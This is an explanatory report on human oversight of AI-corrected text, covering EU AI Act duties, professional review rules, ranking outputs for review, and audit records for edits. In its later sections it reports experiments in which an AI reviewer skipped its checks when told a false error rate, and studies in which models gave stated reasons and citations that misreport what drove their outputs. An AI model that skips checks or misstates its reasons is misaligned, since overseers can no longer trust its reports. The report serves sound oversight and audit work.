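The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A tool that summarises and ranks job applications would probably count as high-risk, but a corrector that tidies customer emails probably would not.

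Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises the main staffing duty in Article 26 as assigning oversight to competent people and giving them the support they need.

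Neither article requires someone to approve every output. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For the job-application tool, a company might have a recruiter read every proposed rejection but only a sample of the other summaries. It could not name the automated corrector as the overseer, because Article 14 requires natural persons.

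How the corrector displays its edits may also matter. A recruiter can't reverse an edit she doesn't know about, and silent replacement makes malfunctions harder for her to notice. Article 14 doesn't mention automated correction, but a provider that shows the edits will find it easier to meet the requirement.

Companies have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for high-risk AI as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so an employer using the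 job-application tool today may already need a person to make the decisions.

### Published text: a label or a review

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires companies to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A company can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus delayed only a separate duty on providers of older systems to mark their output.

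Much corporate text falls outside the rule. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) excludes internal documents, private professional correspondence, a consultant's advice to a client, and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. It also excludes product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The rule does cover a listed company's report for investors published on its website.

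For text within the rule, the Commission states that automated review does not count as human review. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. One of the Commission's examples closely resembles automated correction. In it, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor gives them a superficial grammar check before publication. These articles still need a label. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but the national authorities that enforce the Act are likely to follow them.

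If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the company loses the exception. Suppose a compliance officer approves a sustainability report, and a corrector then changes an emissions figure to match a spreadsheet. The company must either label the report or have someone review it again, even if the new figure is right. The simplest arrangement is to run the corrector before the review and lock the text once it is approved. A verifier can run after that if it only flags problems and leaves any changes to a person.

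The company must also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. The company can hold that responsibility itself, so it doesn't have to name the employee who did the review.

### Lawyers and clinicians

Lawyers are responsible for what they file in court, regardless of who or what drafted it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers must review AI output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. These errors include failing to cite controlling legal authority, which a corrector that checks only the claims in a draft could easily miss. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules on which most US states have based their own.

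The High Court in England took a similar view in *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before the courts. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else did the research. A lawyer who files an automatically corrected draft without checking it is in much the same position as that solicitor. A corrector that looks up every case in an official database would save the lawyer much work, but the lawyer would still be answerable for any false citation it missed.

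Clinicians take on responsibility for a note when they sign it. US federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry in the medical record, in writing or electronically. The rules do not specify how that person should check the entry. Abridge's software drafts and corrects notes before the clinician reads and signs them. If a hospital instead ran a corrector on signed notes, the clinician's name would appear under text they had never seen.

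A California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Correcting a drug name to match a transcript probably doesn't replace anyone's judgement, but deleting a diagnosis because nobody said it aloud might, unless the clinician sees the deletion and can reverse it.

### Text that no rule requires anyone to review

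The European Commission (2025) repeats an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the AI Act. The estimate dates from when the original proposal was drafted and counts systems rather than texts, so it is only a rough guide. But it fits the texts that correctors often handle, such as summaries of internal meetings, drafts of routine emails and answers about opening hours. A customer-service chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require anyone to read its answers.

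A company can be liable for an AI system's answer even if nobody was required to review it. Air Canada, for example, was held liable after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement discount. A contract with a client may also require human review where the law does not.

Whether a text needs human review can depend on how it is used. A corrected summary of customer complaints needs no reviewer while a manager uses it to plan staff training. If she uses it to dismiss an employee named in it, SB 947 or the GDPR may apply. A company should therefore record what each kind of output is for and reconsider the need for review when that purpose changes.

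### Blame without control

Critics object that such duties expose a person to blame without giving them much power to prevent errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer may have no say in which model the company buys, how many outputs she must approve or whether the software shows her its edits. Article 14 calls for her to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness does not give her more time to check. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

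Defenders of these rules can reply that someone has to be accountable, and software cannot be. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, lists accountability as one of three arguments for human oversight, but finds that the Act only partly puts these arguments into practice. The rules also place most of the legal burden on organisations. Under SB 947, the employer has the burden of proof and pays the penalty of $500 per violation. Under the AI Act, the provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to staff it. Because meaningful involvement requires real authority, having a reviewer who cannot change the outcome is evidence against the company.

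This answer is sound as a reading of the law, but companies often fall short of it in practice. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. It found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). Candidates rarely see how a rejection was decided, so a nominal review may go unnoticed for years.

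The objection is strongest for lawyers and clinicians, because their duties are personal and a regulator can discipline them for an error that their employer's software introduced. *Ayinde* partly answers it, since the court also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures. But a junior doctor with 30 corrected notes to sign at the end of a shift has little control over the software or the workload. If she would get into trouble for returning a note unsigned, her signature doesn't show that she reviewed it.

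## Choosing which outputs go to a reviewer

Where no law or professional rule requires human review, a company has to decide which outputs its reviewers will read. It can rarely afford to review everything. If checking an answer takes nine minutes, 1,000 answers a day would keep about 20 people busy full-time. A company that reviews only some outputs should choose them first by how much harm an error could do, then by how doubtful the correction looks, because every automatic measure of doubt misses some errors.

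### A procedure for ranking outputs

Four questions settle most cases:

1. How much harm would a wrong statement do? This depends on what the reader will do with the text. A wrong opening time wastes a customer's trip, while a wrong notice date in a contract summary can tie the company to a supplier for another year.
2. Can the company undo the harm? It can send staff a corrected meeting summary, but once a notice deadline has passed, a correction is useless.
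3. Can the source documents settle the question? If they are silent, out of date or contradictory, a reviewer who has only the same documents can't tell whether the answer is right.
4. Does the correction look uncertain? Two verifiers may have disagreed, for example, or several rewrites may have failed.

A company can answer the questions about harm in advance for each type of output, and let software check for the other problems as each output arrives. The answers then lead to a decision:

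| | The company can undo the harm | The company can't undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Review if the sources can't settle the question or the correction looks uncertain | Always review |
| Minor harm | Release, and check a random sample | Review if the sources can't settle the question or the correction looks uncertain |

Under this rule, the contract summary goes to a reviewer even if it passes every automatic check. If the queue grows too long, the company should delay the waiting outputs or send a fallback message rather than release them unread.

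Any careful reviewer can check a figure against its source, but a question the sources don't settle needs someone with the knowledge or authority to answer it.

### Easy repairs and serious errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a ranking should also favour errors that a reviewer can fix. Their score multiplies the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable and how serious the error would be, then divides by the cost of the review. They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 to be reviewed. Their score selected 144 wrong answers and ranking by risk alone selected about 142, but about 102 of the errors their score selected could be fixed mechanically from the evidence, compared with about 43 for the risk ranking.

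Despite this gain, the new ranking selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, although it selected nearly all the altered numbers. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, their ranking left 67% of the severity-weighted total unreviewed, compared with 55% for ranking by risk alone. Their main measure also did not count withholding an answer that nobody could repair as a benefit, though this is often the right decision when an error would be serious. Fixability is a reasonable way to order minor outputs, but a serious error shouldn't move down the queue because it is hard to fix. The size of the gain in a real queue is unknown, because the errors were artificial and the researchers chose the values for severity and fixability.

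### Warning signs and what they miss

| Warning sign | Why it deserves a look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two verifiers disagree | At least one of them has made a mistake | Errors that both accept |
| Correction took repeated attempts | The new text kept failing the check | Bad edits that passed at the first attempt |
| The corrector deleted a passage | The passage may have contained a correct condition or warning | Conditions that the draft never included |
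| An edit changed a number or a negation | A tiny change can reverse the meaning | Wrong figures that the corrector left alone |
| Sources conflict or are old | The answer may follow the wrong document | A recent document that is wrong |
| The verifier marked a claim unverifiable | The sources may not settle the question | False claims that the sources support |

Disagreement between models helps find bad edits as well as missed errors. In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, the second model judged 95 of the 606 rejected claims to be supported. The human audit found that 72 of these were false alarms and only 13 were hallucinations. If a second verifier supports a claim that the corrector has already changed, the edit has probably damaged a correct sentence, and a reviewer should see both versions.

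Varying the search for evidence also helps show how reliable a rejection is. Claims that the verifier rejected under all four search set-ups were hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% of those it rejected under only one. An edit based on a rejection under only one set-up is therefore a good candidate for review.

Detecting repeated attempts takes no extra work, because the software already counts them. About two thirds of the claims the verifier still rejected after the last round were wrong. But in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the set-up, the correction loop ended with no rejected claims, and some of these answers passed only because the corrector had weakened or spoiled a claim.

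Deleted passages need their own rule, because a later check of the finished text won't reveal them. A company can send a deletion to a reviewer if the lost text contained a date, an amount, or a word such as "unless" or "except". Deleting a greeting or a repeated sentence doesn't need the same attention.

Checking numbers finds the most errors. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations in the cardiology audit, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Masimov and colleagues estimate that software comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the evidence would have caught four of the five errors in their blind audit. The software would have to check every claim, because the corrector had not changed any of the five.

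Simple matching isn't enough, because the wrong year's revenue also appears in the source. Negations are just as easy to get wrong. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which inserting "not" made a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich false, and adding "did not" made a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen true. A filter for changed negations would catch both edits but miss "rises" becoming "falls".

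Conflicts between sources are easiest to detect when every document has a date and a version number. The upload date can be misleading, because someone may have uploaded an old policy last week. Comparing versions doesn't help if the search returns only one of them.

Unverifiable claims often reveal a gap in the company's rules. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* gives the example of a shop whose policy excludes earrings from free returns but doesn't mention nose rings. When a customer asks about returning nose rings, the assistant answers that they aren't eligible. The answer's trust score is 0.58, below the threshold of 0.7, so the software withholds it and can pass the customer to a human agent. The agent can't find the answer in the policy either, so someone has to decide the rule and add it to the policy to keep the question from coming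 back to an agent.

In the same demonstration, a polite statement that the assistant couldn't provide a phone number scored 0.45, lower than the nose-ring answer, even though the statement was unlikely to do much harm. A trust score doesn't measure harm, so a queue that relies on it alone will send trivial answers to reviewers ahead of serious ones.

### Where two models agree

The cardiology study also gives a rough idea of how many errors a company would find by reviewing only disputed claims. The second model disputed 3.7% of the accepted claims in the sample. An estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, based on the blind audit. Disputed claims made up 1.0 percentage points of that total, and claims on which both models agreed made up about 2.2. A reviewer would find an error in about one of every four disputed claims, compared with one in 45 undisputed claims. Starting with the disputed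 claims therefore makes sense, but reviewing only those would miss about two thirds of the estimated errors.

All of this is based on five errors. The disputed share would have been 48% if the internist had found one error instead of two among the undisputed claims, and 24% if she had found three.

The workload is also larger than 3.7% of answers. Each answer contained about seven accepted claims, so up to a quarter of the answers could have contained a disputed one.

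The count also depends on how a company treats uncertainty. The second model marked one of the two undisputed errors "unverifiable", which Masimov and colleagues counted as acceptance. A company that sent such claims to a reviewer would have found that error, but would also have had to review every correct claim marked the same way.

In many tests, a second model is still better at flagging wrong answers than the first model's own uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how surprising a second model found the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than the first model's uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration task in which the first silently wrong translation was discovered because a second model, tried only to save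 money, disagreed about it. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that an output deserves review, but agreement as weak evidence that it is correct.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an output is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in HELM data, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points, so buying the second verifier from another company won't remove the problem. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

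Agreement is less reassuring when the questions are hard. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* found that two models agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 13 of those shared answers (5%) were wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 the same hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but its results are a reason not to release an answer just because a model keeps repeating it.

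### One vendor's rule for skipping review

TruthVouch sells software that compares AI answers about a company with facts the company has approved. In TruthVouch's *Auto-Correction Pipeline*, the default is for a person to approve each correction, but customers can set rules such as these:

- Approve automatically if the severity is low, the confidence is at least 80%, and the fact is neither financial nor about compliance.
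- Approve automatically if the confidence is at least 90% and the change is minor, such as a typo, formatting or a variation of a name.
- Require a person if the severity is critical, the fact is financial or about compliance, or the confidence is below 70%.

The rules are sensibly based on harm as well as confidence, but they can conflict. Suppose the software is 95% confident in a correction that moves a decimal point in a price, and classes the change as formatting. One rule allows the change without review and another requires a person to review it, and the documentation doesn't specify which takes priority. A company should give priority to the rule that requires review, and exclude numbers, negations and people's names from its definition of a minor change.

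A high confidence score also doesn't protect against an approved fact that is out of date. TruthVouch usually makes corrections by adding a fact sheet that AI systems consult for later answers, so one bad approval can affect many customers. It offers a way to roll back bad corrections, but this doesn't help anyone who has already acted on one.

The vendor claims that automatic approval lets through false alarms less than 1% of the time at a high confidence threshold, but it doesn't explain how it measured this. Elsewhere in the documentation, it gives the threshold for low-severity corrections as 85% rather than 80%. Buyers should treat the rules as a template and set the thresholds from their own audits.

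### Everything, edited outputs, or the riskiest outputs

Reviewing every output doesn't depend on warning signs, so it suits small volumes and outputs that could do serious, permanent harm. But with a fixed staff, more outputs leave less time for each, so if a company insists on full coverage, its reviewers may only glance at each output.

Reviewing only edited outputs is easy because the company already has a list of them. It works well for catching introduced errors and needless deletions, but it misses most of the errors the verifier accepted. In the cardiology study, at most 606 of the 1,920 answers (32%) contained a claim that the verifier rejected on its first pass. If the errors it accepted were spread evenly, at least two thirds of them were in answers the corrector never edited. Reviewers who read only the changed sentences would also miss the accepted errors in edited answers.

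Selecting outputs by risk finds more errors for the same effort, but the gain is moderate. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small language models questions about company accounts and ranked the answers for review. Reviewing a random 20% of the answers would catch 20% of the errors. Reviewing the same share, ranked by the model's own rating of whether its answer was true, caught 32% to 37%. Ranking with a classifier that used the model's internal activations raised this to 38% to 45%. Even the best ranking left more than half the errors unreviewed.

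Many errors ranked low because the models made them with high confidence. When a model gave the same answer in all eight repeat attempts, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. The classifier found these confident errors best, but a company can use the classifier only with models it runs itself. Wang also found that it worked less well on a different set of financial questions. The tests covered numerical answers from models much smaller than today's best.

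Any process that selects outputs by risk also needs to check a random sample of the outputs it leaves out. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a model re-examined 300 web pages that an earlier stage had given low priority. The model marked 42 as serious candidates for review, including 15 of the 60 pages with medical context. Only one of the 30 pages in the general low-signal group raised any concern. The sample deliberately favoured risky pages and no person confirmed the labels, so the 42 don't measure how many errors the first stage missed. The results do suggest sampling sensitive topics more heavily than routine ones.

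### How long a check is worth

An independent researcher's preprint from October 2026 offers a way to decide how much time a check deserves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. If the average time to find an existing error is $\kappa$ minutes, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is:

$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Repairing the error costs $R$ minutes, and letting it escape costs $c$ minutes of later work. If a share $q$ of drafts contain an error, the first minutes of checking are the most valuable, because the longer a reviewer looks without finding anything, the less likely another minute is to help. The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking saves less than one minute of expected later work. Solving for that point gives the error rate above which checking pays, $q^{\dagger}$, and the best checking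 time, $V^{*}$:

$$q^{\dagger}=\frac{\kappa}{c-R},\qquad V^{*}=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}\quad\text{if } q>q^{\dagger}$$

If $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$, so that an escaped error counts as ten hours of lost time, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If a better corrector cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the best checking time falls from about 8.9 minutes to 0.8. The escape rate stays at 0.85% because the reviewer spends less time checking. Escapes fall only if the error rate in drafts drops below 0.85%, at which point checking stops, or if something else in the formula changes.

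If links to the evidence made checking easier and halved $\kappa$ to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate would fall to 0.42%, and a draft with a 5% chance of error would need about 6.2 minutes instead of 8.9.

The cost of an escape matters even more. The same formula, with $\kappa$ and $R$ unchanged, gives very different checking times for different outputs:

| Cost of an escaped error | Checking pays above | Best time at a 1% error rate | Best time at a 5% error rate |
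|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | None |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 0.8 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 12.4 minutes | 20.5 minutes |

An output with a 1% chance of a very harmful error deserves more review time than one with a 5% chance of a moderately harmful error. This supports ranking outputs by harm first, although a company can't sensibly measure every harm, such as an injury, in minutes of work.

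The formula assumes that each draft contains at most one important error, every repair is sound, and there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, tries to minimise total time, including time lost to escapes, and commits to a checking time in advance. The formula for the best checking time holds only if the chance of finding an error follows the curve above. Lijo shows that if the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, the escape rate is no longer constant but changes little, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are.

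Automated correction may also break the assumption that $\kappa$ stays the same. Correctors probably remove obvious errors more often than subtle ones, which would make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose correction cuts the error rate from 5% to 1% but doubles $\kappa$ to ten minutes. Checking would then be worthwhile only above an error rate of 1.7%, so the reviewer would stop checking and the escape rate would rise from 0.85% to 1%. A company should therefore time its reviewers on corrected drafts rather than assume that fewer errors make checking easier.

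### When an AI reviewer believes the wrong error rate

The model also predicts that a reviewer who thinks drafts are better than they are will work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers, but they are relevant to a company that uses a second AI model to decide which outputs a person should see.

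Each draft gave nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and contained either no error or one that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each undetected error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

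In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors escaped in 40 drafts. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and looked up nothing for 29 of the same 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes per draft in losses from escaped errors.

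Across these tests, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it. It missed errors because it was given a false rate below 4.5%, and at that rate its instructions came close to implying that it should skip the check.

A warning didn't solve the problem. In another set of 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% error rate unverified but then checked nothing. Errors escaped in 17.5% of the drafts. In a separate test with no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every figure in all 20 drafts. The experiment used one reviewer model and planted errors, but it suggests that leaving a doubtful error rate out of an AI reviewer's instructions is better than including it with a warning.

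## Recording each edit so that it can be audited

When someone finds an error in a released text, the company needs to know whether the drafting model wrote it, the corrector introduced it or a source document contained it. The released text alone doesn't show which, so the company needs an edit record for each correction, with the original text, the changed text, the reason, the evidence and the decision.

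### What an auditor has to reconstruct

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which prompt and settings it used, who approved them, and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many companies these details are scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and emails. The paper proposes a single chronological record that reveals any later tampering.

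That proposal covers the history of a whole system. A corrector needs finer detail, because the same version can make a good edit and a bad one within a minute. An auditor must be able to reconstruct:

- the complete draft, as the model wrote it
- every change, including deletions
- the passages that the verifier and the corrector received
- the versions and settings of each component
- who saw the text, and whether the screen showed them the edits
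- the text that the company released

Answers that passed unchanged also need a short entry. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether the verifier accepted the answer or never checked it, as can happen with Amazon's service.

Running the system again won't replace a missing record. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, only about 12% of the confirmed hallucinations that each search set-up caught were flagged in all three runs, partly because the drafts seem to have differed between runs. Because the researchers had stored an identifier for every passage the verifier read, a second model could judge 906 of the original decisions on the same evidence without a new search.

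### What the products return

The table compares the auditor's questions with the sample responses in Vectara's and Microsoft's documentation.

| Question | Vectara | Microsoft | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model write? | Original text | The flagged passage | The complete draft |
| What changed? | Corrected text | Corrected text | A label: kept, replaced, deleted or not checked |
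| Why? | An explanation in some samples | A reason, in reasoning mode only | A quoted passage and its location |
| Which source? | Not returned | Not returned | Document, version and the passages supplied |
| Which system? | Not returned | Not returned | Model versions, prompts, thresholds and search index |
| Who saw it? | Not returned | Not returned | What the screen showed, the reviewer, the decision and the time |
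| What went out? | Not returned | Not returned | Final text, recipient and time |

The company already has some of this information when it calls the service. For example, a request to Vectara contains the source text and the name of the correction model, so the company's software only has to save them. It should also save each document's version number, because the text alone doesn't show whether a newer version exists.

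Vectara returns an empty string when it deletes a whole text. A poorly designed application might treat this as a failed request and release the original hallucination, so the record needs an explicit "deleted" label. Field names also vary between pages. The sample response for developers uses "corrected_text" for the new text, while Vectara's *Hallucination correction* uses "corrected_summary" and says the response also includes a separate description of what changed and why. A company should design its record around real responses from the version it uses.

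Microsoft recommends its reasoning mode for development and debugging, and its faster mode, which gives no reasons, for live applications. A company that follows this advice will have no recorded reasons for its live edits. The correction sample in the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* has no reason either. When reasoning is on, the response gives the position of the flagged words in the draft but not of the evidence in the source.

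Even the flagged words may not match the draft exactly. In one sample, the submitted answer is "12/hour", but the service returns "12/hour." with an extra full stop and a length of eight characters instead of seven. The company should therefore save an exact copy of the draft before sending it for correction.

### A complete record of one edit

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to summarise its supply contracts. One contract renews for another year on 31 December unless either side gives notice in time. The draft summary lists the notice period as 30 days, and the corrector changes it to 60.

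| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit and output | Edit 20418, contract summary 771, sentence 4 |
| Time of edit | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Draft text | "Either party may end the agreement by giving 30 days' written notice." |
| Corrected text | "Either party may end the agreement by giving 60 days' written notice." |
| Action | Replaced |
| Verifier's verdict | Contradicted by the source, support score 0.04 |
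| Machine's stated reason | "The contract specifies a notice period of 60 days." |
| Quoted evidence | "Either party may terminate this Agreement on sixty (60) days' written notice." |
| Location of evidence | Contract C-118, version 1, clause 14.2, page 9 |
| Fingerprint of source file | 9f3a41c7 (shortened here) |
| Passages given to drafting model | C-118, version 2, clauses 3.1, 14.1 and 14.2 |
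| Passages given to verifier and corrector | C-118, version 1, clauses 9.4, 14.2 and 14.3 |
| Search index for drafting | Built 2 March 2026 |
| Search index for checking | Built 20 February 2026 |
| Models | Drafter 5.2, verifier 3.1, corrector 3.1 |
| Settings | Prompt set 12, support threshold 0.50, one correction round |
| Approval of settings | Head of contract operations, 12 January 2026 |
| Check after correction | Accepted, support score 0.98 |
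| Shown to reviewer | Corrected text only, with no highlighting |
| Reviewer's decision | Reviewer 7 approved without changes at 10:44 and did not open the source |
| Released text | Same as corrected text, sent to the purchasing team at 10:45 |
| Storage | Delete text on 31 March 2028 unless a legal hold applies |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a code that software computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the stored contract is the one the corrector read.

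The auditor opens version 1 of the contract and finds the quoted sentence in clause 14.2. The quotation is accurate and supports the edit, so an auditor who checked nothing else would pass it.

But the company's contract register shows that version 2 replaced version 1 on 1 March 2026 and cut the notice period to 30 days. The draft was right, and the corrector introduced an error. A manager who read the summary in mid-November would conclude that the deadline had passed on 1 November, although the company could still cancel until 1 December.

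This happened because the drafting model searched an index that included version 2, while the verifier and corrector searched an older index that the company had not updated since before the new contract took effect. The auditor can now look for every edit since 1 March that relied on the old index and check whether it used a contract that had since been replaced. The record also shows that the reviewer had no indication of an edit, so the company should change the reviewer's screen as well as update the index.

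With only the original text, the corrected text and the stated reason, the auditor would probably have opened the current contract, seen 30 days, and concluded that the correction model had invented the 60-day figure. The company might then have replaced the model and left the old index in place.

This audit depends on the company keeping superseded documents. If someone had saved version 2 over version 1, the quotation would no longer match anything on file.

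### Reasons that can be checked

The record keeps the machine's stated reason separate from the quoted evidence because an auditor can use them differently. Software can search the stored contract for the quoted sentence and reject the edit if the sentence isn't there. A person can then judge whether the sentence supports the change and whether the contract was the right document to consult. An auditor can't check a stated reason such as "The contract specifies a notice period of 60 days" without a document and a location.

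Deletions are harder to check because text is usually deleted for not appearing in the source, and no quotation can prove that. For example, Vectara's sample explanation for an empty correction is that it found no source for the claim that the Earth has three moons. The record therefore has to list the passages the verifier received, and the auditor has to search the rest of the document.

Models often get such reasons wrong. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates using short profiles and to name what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific reasons, the fact that the model called missing was in the profile. Asking for a reason made models much more likely to give one, but did not make their choices more accurate. The models were far smaller than the best of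 2026, so the rate may not apply to a commercial corrector. A company can measure its own rate by checking a sample of deletions against the full source.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

The reason recorded for an edit can be true without being what drove the model's output. An auditor can still judge whether the edit was correct by comparing it with the source, but the difference matters when the company wants to find the cause of an error and prevent the next one.

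Citations have the same problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a stricter control. They copied four words from a cited answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that statement, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

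The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on questions from RAGTruth. These figures measure how easily a citation can be moved, not the share of wrong citations in ordinary use. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful. Training three related models to give correct answers brought no clear improvement. For an edit record, software should therefore log every passage it gave the model, instead of relying on the model to name the one it used.

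A model's written reasons for a choice can leave out something that influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points.

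The six models are now old, and the labels were invented and irrelevant to quality, whereas a corrector often should prefer the newer document. But a verifier may also respond to a file's title or supposed author, and an auditor who reads only the verifier's stated reasons could miss this.

The most favourable evidence comes from newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the gain is:

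$$G=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the mistakes, so $G$ is 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from another model, even a stronger one, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

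However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the vehicle into the men. Larger commercial models were not consistently more faithful, so a company can't assume that a newer corrector solves the problem.

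Together these studies support using explanations to look for patterns across many edits. If a missing clause comes up in hundreds of reasons, the search is probably splitting documents in the wrong place. For a single disputed edit, the stated reason is a lead to investigate but weak evidence. Whether it helps a reviewer catch the error is a separate question.

To find out what caused an edit, an auditor can change the evidence and run the corrector again. In the contract example, the auditor would replace version 1 of clause 14.2 with version 2 and see whether the corrector still changes 30 days to 60. The auditor should also try an unrelated change for comparison, because just altering a passage can affect the result. In one of Rastogi's tests, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile switched the model's choice more often than adding it to the profile of a candidate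 the model hadn't mentioned.

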